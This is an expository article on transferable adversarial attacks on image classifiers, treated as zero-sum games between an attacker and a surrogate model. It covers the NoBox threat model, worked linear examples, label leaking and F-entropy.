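# Transferable adversarial attacks as zero-sum games between an attacker and a surrogate model

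## Attacks on a model that the attacker cannot see or query

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and a small deliberate change to a photograph, often too small for a person to notice, can make a network give it the wrong label. The changed input is called an adversarial example. An attacker can find one by working on the network itself or by sending it many trial images and observing its answers. A transfer attack can work without either kind of access. The attacker crafts the example on a surrogate model, a stand-in they control, and then uses it on the target model, the classifier they want to fool. Some researchers treat the crafting as a zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to fool the surrogate while the surrogate's parameters change to make this harder.

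### The ordinary attack

Write $f_\theta$ for a classifier with parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts), $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. A loss function $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how badly the output fits the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is near zero when the network gives $y$ a high probability and grows without limit as that probability falls. Training holds the data fixed and changes $\theta$ to make the average loss small. An attack holds $\theta$ fixed and changes the input to make the loss large:

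$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y).$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, uses $\epsilon = 16/255$, which lets each pixel value change by up to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The budget stands in for the requirement that a person would still see the same thing. Without it, the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat.

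The attacker wants the model to make an error, but the error is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient, so the attacker raises the loss instead. (Textbooks call a loss used this way a "surrogate loss", a term unrelated to surrogate models.) In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes are enough, starting with a linear score $w^\top x$. Changing every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights and $n$ is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so individually invisible changes can add up to a large shift in the score. Neural networks are not linear, but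 they are close enough to linear over short distances for the same method to work. This gives the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.

Repeating the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ gives a stronger attack:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t), y))\big).$$

In each round, the attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises it. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), even though it increases the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final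 losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments support this for the networks they tested but don't prove it, and they cover only attacks where the attacker has the target network's gradients.

### Three kinds of access

An outside attacker usually does not meet that last condition. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and can run the attack above directly. In a query attack, the attacker has no parameters but can send inputs to the target and use its outputs, either probabilities or only labels, to improve the perturbation. In a no-query attack, the attacker sends the target nothing before the finished adversarial example.

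An attacker who cannot see or query the target model may still know something about it. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) calls this setting NoBox and gives the attacker a dataset similar to the target's training data and a hypothesis class, which is a set of models assumed to include the target. The class can be as narrow as the target alone or as wide as every network of some architecture. The strength of a claim that an attack works "without access" therefore depends on how wide the class was, since a narrow class gives the attacker much of the information that access would provide.

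Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider transfer the most realistic threat of the three. Companies guard their models' parameters closely and can limit how many queries a customer sends, but neither measure does much to stop an attacker who needs to submit only one input.

### How researchers found transfer

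The idea of attacking a surrogate model is slightly older than the term "adversarial example". In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied malware detectors for PDF files. They compared an attacker who knew the detector with one who knew only its type and its input features. The second attacker collected data from the same source, trained a surrogate classifier on it and used gradient descent to attack the surrogate. Because the surrogate might be unreliable where it had seen little data, they added a term to the objective that kept the attack near known legitimate files.

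Later in 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that the phenomenon was much more general. They split a set of handwritten digits into two halves of 30,000 images each and trained networks on each half. Examples that fooled one network every time fooled a network from the other half only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly two thirds, the rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of the new size. Memorising the same data could not explain this, because the two networks had no training images in common.

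A year later, Goodfellow and his co-authors offered an explanation. If the direction of the perturbation matters and the exact point it reaches does not, then adversarial examples fill broad regions, and two models that have learned similar weights for the same task will share many of these examples. To test this, they measured how often different models made the same mistake on examples crafted against a deep network. When the deep network and a simple linear classifier both erred, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a deliberately non-linear model, the figure was only 54.3%. Linearity therefore seems to account for a good part of transfer, though the researchers acknowledge that it does not explain all of it.

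The attacks became practical in 2016, when *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* described training surrogate networks on labels obtained from the target with about 2,000 queries. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow then showed that the surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples they had crafted on a logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. They also used 800 queries to train a surrogate and made a commercial Amazon classifier misclassify 96.19% of its inputs. These transfer attacks still required queries, because the surrogate learned from the target's answers.

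*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) brought no-query attacks to large photographs and began the practice of using several surrogates at once. It used five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 100 images that all five classified correctly. When attacks were crafted on one network, another network still classified between 5% and 39% of the images correctly, depending on the pair. Targeted attacks rarely transferred, with the second network giving the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time.

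Their remedy was based on a guess that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They averaged the output probabilities of four networks, attacked the average, and tested the resulting images on a fifth network. It classified at most 6% of the images correctly, even though the perturbations were smaller than before, and gave the attacker's chosen label for 11% to 46% of them. They also tested Clarifai, a commercial service whose models and data they knew nothing about. There, 76% of the targeted examples from an ensemble produced labels irrelevant to the true one, compared with 57% for a single network.

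How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the pairing of surrogate and target models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from "a few percent to almost 100%". Transfer attacks still work on newer systems. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a targeted attack that succeeds 85.5% of the time on average against six commercial models that take both images and text.

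### The vocabulary of games

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Here the payoff is either the model's loss or the share of images it gets wrong. The attacker tries to raise this payoff, while the other player sets the model's parameters to keep it low.

Suppose, as a first example, that the model has two versions, A and B, and the attacker has two perturbations, one that fools only A and one that fools only B. This is a matching game, and the entries in its payoff matrix are the attacker's payoffs.

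| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation a | 1 | 0 |
| Perturbation b | 0 | 1 |

A pure strategy is a single fixed move. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. No pair of pure strategies is stable here, because one player can always do better by switching. If the model is A, the attacker's best response is perturbation a. The best model against a is B, the attacker's best response to B is b, and so on.

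The most the attacker can guarantee is a payoff of 0, because for every perturbation there is a version of the model that resists it. This value is the max-min, the maximum over the attacker's moves of the minimum over the model's. Each version of the model also has some perturbation that fools it, so the model player cannot guarantee holding the attacker's payoff below 1, the min-max. In any zero-sum game the max-min is at most the min-max, because a player who knows the opponent's move before choosing can do at least as well as one who doesn't.

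Mixed strategies, which choose among moves at random with fixed probabilities, close the gap in this game. If the attacker plays a with probability $p$, the attack succeeds with probability $p$ against model A and $1-p$ against model B. The attacker's guarantee is the smaller of the two, which is largest at $p = \tfrac12$. By the same calculation, the model player should choose each version half the time. Both guarantees are then $\tfrac12$, which is the value of the game, the payoff when both players play optimally and the order of moves makes no difference. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing alone. An attacker who always plays a fails against B, but one who mixes evenly succeeds half the time against either version, without needing any information about the target.

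In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice first, and the other, the follower, responds knowing that choice. The idea comes from economics, where a company can profit from setting its output first, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains. In a zero-sum game, leading never helps. Committing to a pure strategy in the table above hurts the leader badly, but committing to a mixed strategy does no harm as long as the follower sees only the probabilities and not which action was drawn.

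Fenaux et al. describe full-access and query attacks as Stackelberg games with the defender as leader, because the attacker can react to the actual model. They treat a transfer attack as a simultaneous-move game. The moves count as simultaneous because the attacker cannot see the target, even if it has existed for years.

Adversarial training, the standard defence, also has this form. It trains a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

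$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The model leads and the attacker replies. An attacker who cannot see the target faces the opposite order, and has to choose a perturbation that will hold up against whichever model turns out to be there.

Games between a learner and an adversary predate the transfer games. *Strategic Classification* (2015) traces them from early zero-sum models of spam and intrusion detection to the work of Brückner and Scheffer. In their 2011 Stackelberg prediction game, the learner commits to a model and an adversary then alters the data. In a 2012 version, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) also describes, both move at once, and the equilibrium is unique under certain conditions. These earlier games were meant to produce a better classifier,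 whereas the transfer games are meant to produce an attack.

### What goes wrong with a fixed surrogate

The game is needed because surrogate and target differ, so the best attack on one may not be the best attack on the other. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues suggests how large this difference is. They crafted attacks on ResNet-50, all with the same budget, and counted how often each attack fooled that network and others. The iterated attack is the projected gradient method above with ten steps. The momentum version carries over part of each earlier step into the next.

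| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Iterated | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Iterated with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |

Going from one step to ten doubles the success rate on the surrogate and cuts it by a third or more on the three other networks. Some of this drop may be due to perturbation size, since a single step moves almost every pixel by the full budget, while later steps in an iterated attack can reverse earlier ones and leave a smaller perturbation overall. But the usual explanation is that the longer search fits the perturbation too closely to the surrogate, much as a model overfits its training data. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) presents momentum and many related methods as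 remedies for this overfitting.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found an example of how an attack might fit only its surrogate. For one photograph, they mapped where each of their five networks gave the right label on a plane through the image. The outer boundaries of these regions lined up well, but VGG-16's region contained a small hole where it gave a wrong label, and none of the other networks had a hole there. An attacker working on VGG-16 and allowed only small changes to the image could land in that hole and fully succeed against VGG-16, with no reason to expect the result to fool any other model.

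Averaging over several networks makes such a hole less useful, because the other members of the ensemble vote against it. The members are still fixed, though, and a long enough search can fit their average too. The game goes further and lets the surrogate change in reply:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \min_{\omega}\; L(f_\omega(x+\delta), y),$$

with $\omega$ for the surrogate's parameters. Bose and colleagues built their 2020 game on this order of moves, and the idea is still in use. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, argue that separately tuned attacks end up "overfitting surrogate-specific artifacts", and they update the surrogate's parameters alongside the perturbation, with an extra term that keeps the surrogate accurate on the unchanged image. If a perturbation works only because of a hole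 in the surrogate, the surrogate's next update can fill the hole and the attacker has to look elsewhere. Whatever still fools the surrogate after its best reply would fool every model that the surrogate could have become, at least to the same degree of loss. Whether the target is one of those models is an assumption about the hypothesis class, and no amount of play against the surrogate can test it.

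## Setting up the game and solving a small case

An attack on a surrogate carries over to the target only if something ties the two models together. Bose and colleagues spell out this tie in their NoBox threat model, which lists what the attacker has in a no-query attack:

- the target examples $\mathcal D$, the labelled inputs that the attacker wants to corrupt;
- a hypothesis class $\mathcal F$ that contains the target model $f_t$;
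- a reference dataset $\mathcal D_{\text{ref}}$ that resembles the target's training data, for instance a fresh sample from the same source;
- the ability to train a surrogate $f$, which can be any member of $\mathcal F$.

The attacker knows nothing else about $f_t$ and sends it no queries.

### What the threat model assumes

The class $\mathcal F$ contains everything the attacker believes about the target, including its architecture, training method and regularisation. A wider class is more likely to include the target. Bose and colleagues note that a class of DenseNets, an architecture with many connections between layers, can also represent ordinary convolutional networks. But with a wider class, the attacker has to prepare for the best defender in a larger set, and the worked example below shows that this can eliminate the attacker's entire gain.

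The reference data may matter as much as the class. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, sort an attacker's knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training procedure and any defence. Within each category they rank items by what an attacker could work out from them, so the exact architecture ranks above a list of architectures that includes the right one. They also separate the target's own training set from other samples of the same distribution. They conclude from a survey of published attacks that information about the training data or the training process can make up for missing information about the model, and that transfer attacks using it are almost as potent. An attacker described as having "no access" may therefore still be much stronger than that label implies if they have a large reference dataset.

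Other researchers use "no-box" for stricter settings. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, allow the attacker neither a large training set nor a model that someone else trained on one. Their attacker has at most 20 images from two classes and trains a small surrogate on them for each attack. With 10 face images per attack, they cut the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition system from 100% to 15.40%. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also requires a small sample, because an attacker with as much data as the target's owner could train a close copy of the target, which would make the ban on using its training data pointless. By contrast, the threat model in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) is defined by zero queries and no access to the target's parameters or gradients. Someone judging a "no-box" result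 should check how much data the attacker had, since it could be twenty images or many thousands.

### The payoff and the order of moves

The attacker's move is a generator $g$, a function that takes an input $x$, its correct label $y$ and a random number $z$ and returns an attacked input. The other player chooses the surrogate $f$. The payoff is the surrogate's average loss on the attacked inputs,

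$$V(f,g)=\mathbb E\big[L(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y)\big],$$

where the average runs over the examples in $\mathcal D$ and the random draws of $z$. The attacker wants a generator that keeps this payoff high even after the surrogate's best reply, so the game is

$$\max_{g\in\mathcal G_\epsilon}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;V(f,g).$$

The set $\mathcal G_\epsilon$ contains the generators that stay within the perturbation budget, meaning that $g(x,y,z)$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$ for every input $x$, label $y$ and random draw $z$. An attacker therefore can't exceed $\epsilon$ on one image and compensate with a smaller change to another. *IFT 6756* (Godbout, Mercier and Raparthy, 2021), the notes to a course that Gidel taught, adds that the result must also be a valid input. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacked image's pixel values must stay in that range.

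The random number makes the generator a mixed strategy, because the same photograph can receive different perturbations with different probabilities. The generator also needs the label, which identifies the answer the perturbation should steer the model away from. Relying on the label is both a strength and a weakness.

The average over $\mathcal D$ is also essential. If the game covered a single image, the best surrogate would output $y$ for every input, and the attacker would gain nothing. Over a whole dataset, one surrogate has to classify all the attacked inputs, so the attacker's task is to turn $\mathcal D$ into a dataset whose labels no member of $\mathcal F$ can predict well. The surrogate trains on attacked inputs with their correct labels, data that the target's owner never had.

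The attacker moves first in the formula because they must submit their inputs without knowing which member of $\mathcal F$ will receive them. Bose and colleagues argue that such an attacker can't hope to do better than they would if the target were the best defender in the class.

The NeurIPS meta-review of Bose and colleagues' paper describes the setting slightly differently, as one where neither side has access to the other's actions. This is compatible with the formula, since a player who must move without knowing the other's action and wants a guarantee looks for the move with the best worst case.

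### The loss and the weight on clean accuracy

Bose and colleagues use cross-entropy for $L$. It is convex in the classifier's output, which their existence proof requires, and it has useful gradients. But with cross-entropy, the attacker's payoff rises when the surrogate becomes less confident in a right answer, or more confident in a wrong one, even if its answer doesn't change.

The game so far has a more practical flaw. The best reply to an attack might be a strange classifier that handles attacked images well and ordinary ones badly, and nobody would deploy such a model. In a blog post about the game, Bose and colleagues ask what the point would be of attacking a classifier that already performs poorly. They therefore add $C(f)$, the surrogate's average loss on the clean reference data, with a weight $\lambda$:

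$$\max_{g\in\mathcal G_\epsilon}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\big[V(f,g)+\lambda\,C(f)\big].$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is the original game. As $\lambda$ grows, the surrogate can give up less clean accuracy for resistance. If only one classifier in $\mathcal F$ minimises the clean loss, then in the limit the surrogate must be that classifier, and the game becomes the ordinary attack on a fixed model, which Liu and colleagues call the "vanilla transfer attack". Bose and colleagues found that their most effective attacks needed a non-zero $\lambda$.

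The generator doesn't appear in the second term, so the attacker can influence that term only through the surrogate's reply. Reports of attack strength should give the first term separately, because a larger $\lambda$ raises the total payoff without making the attack any better.

### The linear case

With two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a linear classifier $f_w(x)=w^\top x$, one can solve the game on paper. The classifier's answer is the sign of $w^\top x$, and cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss

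$$\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x}\big).$$

The product $y\,w^\top x$ is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. The loss falls as the margin grows, so the attacker wants to make the margin as small as possible.

With $w$ fixed for now, adding a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$ changes the margin by $y\,w^\top\delta=y\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each $\delta_i$ can take any value from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ independently of the others, so the attacker can minimise each term separately. Choosing $\delta_i=-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ does this, and lowers the margin by $\epsilon|w_i|$ per term. The total drop is $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This attack is the fast gradient sign method, which gives the exact worst case for a linear classifier. Godbout and colleagues write out the same calculation line by line.

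Facing this attack, the best linear surrogate solves

$$w^*\in\arg\min_w\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big)\Big],$$

a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, and the matching attack is

$$g^*(x,y)=x-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*).$$

This derivation let the attacker see $w$ before choosing the attack, but a no-query attack has to be chosen first. For the pair to be a Nash equilibrium, the surrogate must also gain nothing by changing its weights while the attack stays fixed. Against the fixed attack $g^*$, the $\|w\|_1$ in the exponent becomes $w^\top\mathrm{sign}(w^*)$. If no entry of $w^*$ is zero, small changes to the weights don't change their signs, so the two expressions agree near $w^*$. The loss against the fixed attack therefore has zero slope at $w^*$. This loss is also convex in $w$, so $w^*$ minimizes it, and neither player can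 gain by changing strategy alone.

The generator needs no random number in this case. Bose and colleagues warn that this is specific to linear classifiers and that an equilibrium generally needs a mixed strategy. The penalty also depends on how the attacker measures the budget. If the budget limited Euclidean distance, for example, $\epsilon$ would multiply the Euclidean length of $w$.

Standard L1 regularisation adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss itself, whereas the penalty here is inside the logarithm, where it lowers the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues, who derived this form of training in 2014, point out that this penalty can disappear once the classifier is confident enough, while the standard one remains however large the margins are. On handwritten digits, one type of neural network trained well on attacked images with $\epsilon=0.25$, but a standard L1 penalty on its first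 layer was too strong even at a coefficient of 0.0025 and left the network with over 5% error on its training data.

They also tried the attack on a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon=0.25$.

### A worked example with one input

Let the input be a single number, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and let the label agree with its sign 90% of the time. The classifier is $wx$ and the budget is $\epsilon=0.3$.

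Without an attack, the margin is $w$ in 90% of cases and $-w$ in the rest, so the average loss is

$$0.9\log(1+e^{-w})+0.1\log(1+e^{w}).$$

The loss is smallest, at 0.325, when the classifier gives the more likely label a probability of 0.9, which happens at $w=\ln 9\approx 2.197$. No classifier can do better on these inputs, because the labels are partly random.

Now the attacker moves. Since $w$ is positive, the attack is $x-0.3y$. When the label agrees with the input, the attack shrinks the input from size 1 to 0.7, and when they disagree, it stretches the input to 1.3. The loss becomes

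$$0.9\log(1+e^{-0.7w})+0.1\log(1+e^{1.3w}).$$

Setting its slope to zero gives $0.63/(1+e^{0.7w})=0.13/(1+e^{-1.3w})$, which has the numerical solution $w\approx 2.045$. The equilibrium loss is 0.465, and every linear classifier has at least this loss on the attacked inputs. A target trained in the ordinary way, with $w=\ln 9$, has a loss of 0.466, so in this case the surrogate's best reply lowers the loss by less than 0.001.

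Bose and colleagues describe the general effect as a shift of the two class means towards the decision boundary. Here the mean input moves from 0.8 to 0.5 for label $+1$ and from $-0.8$ to $-0.5$ for label $-1$.

The attack doesn't cause any new errors, though. A change of 0.3 can't alter the sign of an input of size 1, so a classifier with positive weight is wrong in 10% of cases both before and after the attack. But at equilibrium it gives the right label a probability of 0.81 in the easy cases, down from 0.90, and 0.07 in the hard ones, down from 0.10. Since a guarantee about the loss doesn't carry over to the error rate, anyone who reports the value of such a game should report the error rate too.

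Adding the clean-accuracy term with $\lambda=1$ moves the surrogate's weight to about 2.13, between the equilibrium weight and the ordinary one. The total payoff rises to 0.79, of which the attack accounts for 0.466. The attack is the same for every $\lambda$ because it depends only on the sign of $w$, so the ordinary attack on a fixed surrogate would also have found it. Solving the game only adds the result that no linear classifier can avoid this attack.

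With a larger budget, the attack that is stronger on the fixed surrogate can be weaker once the surrogate can reply. Suppose $\epsilon=0.9$. Against the fixed surrogate $w=\ln 9$, the attacker's best choice is to use the whole budget and shift every input by 0.9 against its label, which gives a loss of 0.949. A shift of 0.8 gives only 0.845. But after the full shift, the inputs point slightly towards the wrong label on average, and a classifier with a negative weight can use this. The best linear reply, at $w\approx-0.6$, lowers the loss to 0.679. After the smaller shift, the inputs point towards neither label on average, so the best weight is zero and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$, the same as for a coin flip.

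This is also why the linear solution requires that $w^*$ have no zero entry. At $\epsilon=0.9$ the penalised regression gives $w^*=0$, so the attacker can't use its sign to choose which way to shift. If each player kept playing the best reply to the other's last move, the weight would alternate between positive and negative forever.

### When the classifier can recover the label

Return to $\epsilon=0.3$ and look at where the attacked inputs are. They have size 0.7 if the label agrees with the sign and 1.3 if it doesn't. A linear classifier can't use this, but a slightly richer one can. Consider the cubic

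$$f(x)=x\ln 9+t\,x(1-x^2).$$

The factor $1-x^2$ is positive at size 0.7 and negative at size 1.3, so for large $t$ the cubic has the same sign as small inputs and the opposite sign to large ones, which gives the right label every time. The loss is about 0.006 at $t=10$ and approaches zero as $t$ grows. The attack therefore reveals the label to such a classifier, even in the 10% of cases where the clean inputs could not have predicted it.

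The same thing happens with real networks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on examples from the fast gradient sign method and found that it became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. A one-step attack that starts from the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way that the network can learn to recognise. They also counted 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images in an older handwritten-digit classifier at $\epsilon=0.3$. The effect disappeared when they used a many-step attack or one that didn't use the true label, and they recommended replacing the true label with the model's own prediction.

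In the small example, the classifier predicts the sign of $x$ as the label. Attacking this classifier shrinks every input $x$ to $0.7x$, whatever its true label. The table gives the loss under each attack, and the zero entry is a limit.

| Attack | Linear, trained on clean inputs | Best linear reply | Best cubic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Against the true label, $x-0.3y$ | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0 |
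| Against the predicted label, $0.7x$ | 0.348 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The second attack leaks no information about the true label, but a linear surrogate can undo it completely by raising its weight from 2.20 to 3.14. The attacker's only lasting gain against linear classifiers comes from using the true label, and a cubic classifier can exploit that use of the label.

Suppose then that $\mathcal F$ contains every possible classifier. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can't move $+1$ and $-1$ to the same point, so a classifier can always identify the original input and, from that alone, reach a loss of 0.325. The attacker can't remove information and can only add some by accident, so they can do no better than leave the inputs alone. They would need a budget of at least 1 to move every input to zero and force the loss up to $\ln 2$.

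This worst case is very pessimistic about real targets, because a cubic with a large $t$ resists the attack only because it was trained on attacked inputs. Suppose the target's owner fits $ax+bx^3$ to the clean data by gradient descent, starting from zero. Clean inputs have $x=x^3$, so the two weights stay equal and end at $\tfrac12\ln 9$ each. This classifier has a loss of 0.635 on the attacked inputs, which is worse than that of any sensible linear classifier the owner might have trained. The attack is therefore very effective against an ordinary cubic, even though it is worthless against the best one.

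The weight $\lambda$ is meant to exclude implausible targets, but no value of $\lambda$ excludes the cubic, even when $t$ is large. The term $t\,x(1-x^2)$ is zero at $+1$ and $-1$, so the cubic has the best possible clean loss for every $t$. Clean accuracy constrains a classifier only where there are clean data. To exclude the large-$t$ cubic, the attacker would have to build the training method into the hypothesis class. The threat model allows this, but a training method is much harder to write down than an architecture.

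### F-entropy

Bose and colleagues have a name for the quantity in the last two columns of the table. For a distribution $p$ of inputs and labels, the F-entropy is the lowest average loss that any classifier in the class can reach on it:

$$H_{\mathcal F}(p)=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

The inner minimum of the game is the F-entropy of the attacked dataset, so the attacker looks for the attacked dataset with the highest F-entropy. With the clean-accuracy term, the attacker maximises the F-entropy of a mixture in which a share $1/(1+\lambda)$ is attacked data and the rest is reference data. The two shares are equal at $\lambda=1$.

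F-entropy can only fall or stay the same as the class grows, because the minimum runs over more classifiers and the old ones are all still available. It has a floor. If the class contains every classifier, the best one gives each label its true probability given the input, and its loss is the conditional entropy

$$H(y\mid x)=-\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid x)\ln p(y\mid x)\Big].$$

Bose and colleagues leave out the minus sign. Without it, the quantity is negative or zero, and an attacker who maximised it would make the labels easier to predict. In the example, the clean data have a conditional entropy of 0.325, and the attack $x-0.3y$ lowers it to zero while raising the F-entropy for linear classifiers to 0.465.

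The same change can make the data both more informative and harder to classify. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) studies almost the same quantity and gives encryption as an example. An encrypted message contains all the information in the plain text, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing. Similarly, a linear classifier can't use the difference between 0.7 and 1.3 in the attacked inputs.

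The idea appeared earlier in statistics. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, define an entropy for any loss function as the lowest expected loss a decision maker can achieve. They show that, under fairly general conditions, maximising this entropy and minimising the worst-case loss are the problems that "Nature" and the decision maker solve in the same zero-sum game. In the attack game, the generator plays Nature's role, so the loss determines what kind of uncertainty the attacker creates. If the payoff in the example were the error rate instead of cross-entropy, the entropy for linear classifiers would be 10% both with and without the attack, and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 would gain nothing.

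In practice we have only a sample from $p$. Xu and colleagues bound the error of estimating their information measure from data, and the bound typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size if the class isn't too complex. With a small sample, a rich class can memorize the attacked points and make the F-entropy look lower than it is, so it is safer to measure it on held-out data.

### The two-moons illustration

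Bose and colleagues illustrate this with two moons, a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane, one for each class. They use logistic regression with three sets of features: the raw coordinates, polynomials up to degree 3, and polynomials up to degree 5. Each set gives a family of classifiers that contains the previous one. The generator is deterministic and searches a grid around every point for the position with the highest loss. They alternate between fitting the best classifier to the current attacked data and computing the best attack on that classifier.

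Against linear classifiers, the attack moves all points of one class by the same amount in the same direction, as the formula for $g^*$ implies. Against polynomial classifiers, it pushes the tips of the two crescents closer together, where the gap for the curved boundary is narrowest. The F-entropy is necessarily lower for larger classes of classifiers.

Mofakhami (2022), a student in Gidel's course, repeated the experiment in *Hacker Report on the Adversarial Example Games paper* with $\epsilon=0.2$, trying 500 random positions around each point instead of a grid. The F-entropies were in the same order and levelled off for all three classes. In a separate run with the exact linear attack, the classifier's weights kept moving closer to the solution of the penalised regression. Mofakhami also replaced the square budget with a circular one. The F-entropies were then slightly smaller, and the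 linear attack moved points mostly at right angles to the decision boundary instead of to a corner of the square.

The reproduction needed only eight minutes of computing, but it took more work than that to get right. Mofakhami found the paper's description of the set-up insufficient, and the estimated F-entropy depended strongly on when training stopped. Mofakhami chose a stopping rule that would bring the values close to the published ones, so their closeness is not independent evidence, though the order of the three classes probably is. The inputs also had to be rescaled to zero mean and unit variance. Without rescaling, the degree-5 classifier failed completely even on clean data, although its class contains every linear classifier and the linear one did well. F-entropy is a minimum over the whole class, and a training run can only give an upper bound on it. If a larger class seems to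 have a higher F-entropy on the same data, the optimiser probably hasn't found the best classifier in that class.

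## Checking that an equilibrium exists and what it guarantees

An attacker who looks for the attacked dataset with the highest F-entropy is working on the max-min side of the game, where the attacker moves first and the best classifier in $\mathcal F$ replies. This search makes sense even if the game has no equilibrium. If an equilibrium exists, the min-max side, where the classifier moves first, has the same value, so an attacker who can't see the best classifier is guaranteed as much as one who can. An equilibrium is also a target for training. Bose and colleagues point out that it is a stationary point of gradient descent-ascent, in which each player repeatedly adjusts its parameters in its own favour, so training that reaches it will stay there.

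Proposition 1 of their paper gives conditions under which the two sides agree:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\max_{g\in\mathcal G_\epsilon}\big[V(f,g)+\lambda C(f)\big]=\max_{g\in\mathcal G_\epsilon}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[V(f,g)+\lambda C(f)\big].$$

It assumes that

- the loss is convex in the classifier's output, as cross-entropy is;
- the distance that defines the budget is convex;
- the attacker can use any measurable generator within the budget, which excludes only pathological functions;
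- the class $\mathcal F$ is convex, meaning that for any two classifiers it also contains every weighted average of their outputs.

### From generators to distributions

The proof starts by changing what the attacker chooses. A generator $g$, applied to the data with random draws of $z$, produces a distribution $p_g$ of attacked inputs and labels. The payoff depends on $g$ only through this distribution. If there are finitely many possible inputs, it is

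$$V(f,g)=\sum_{x',\,y}p_g(x',y)\,L(f(x'),y).$$

For a fixed classifier, the payoff is linear in $p_g$ because it is a sum weighted by $p_g$. An attacker who flips a coin between two generators therefore gets the average of their payoffs. For a fixed $p_g$, the payoff is convex in $f$ because it is a weighted average of losses that are convex in the classifier's outputs. The clean-accuracy term is also convex in $f$ and doesn't depend on $p_g$.

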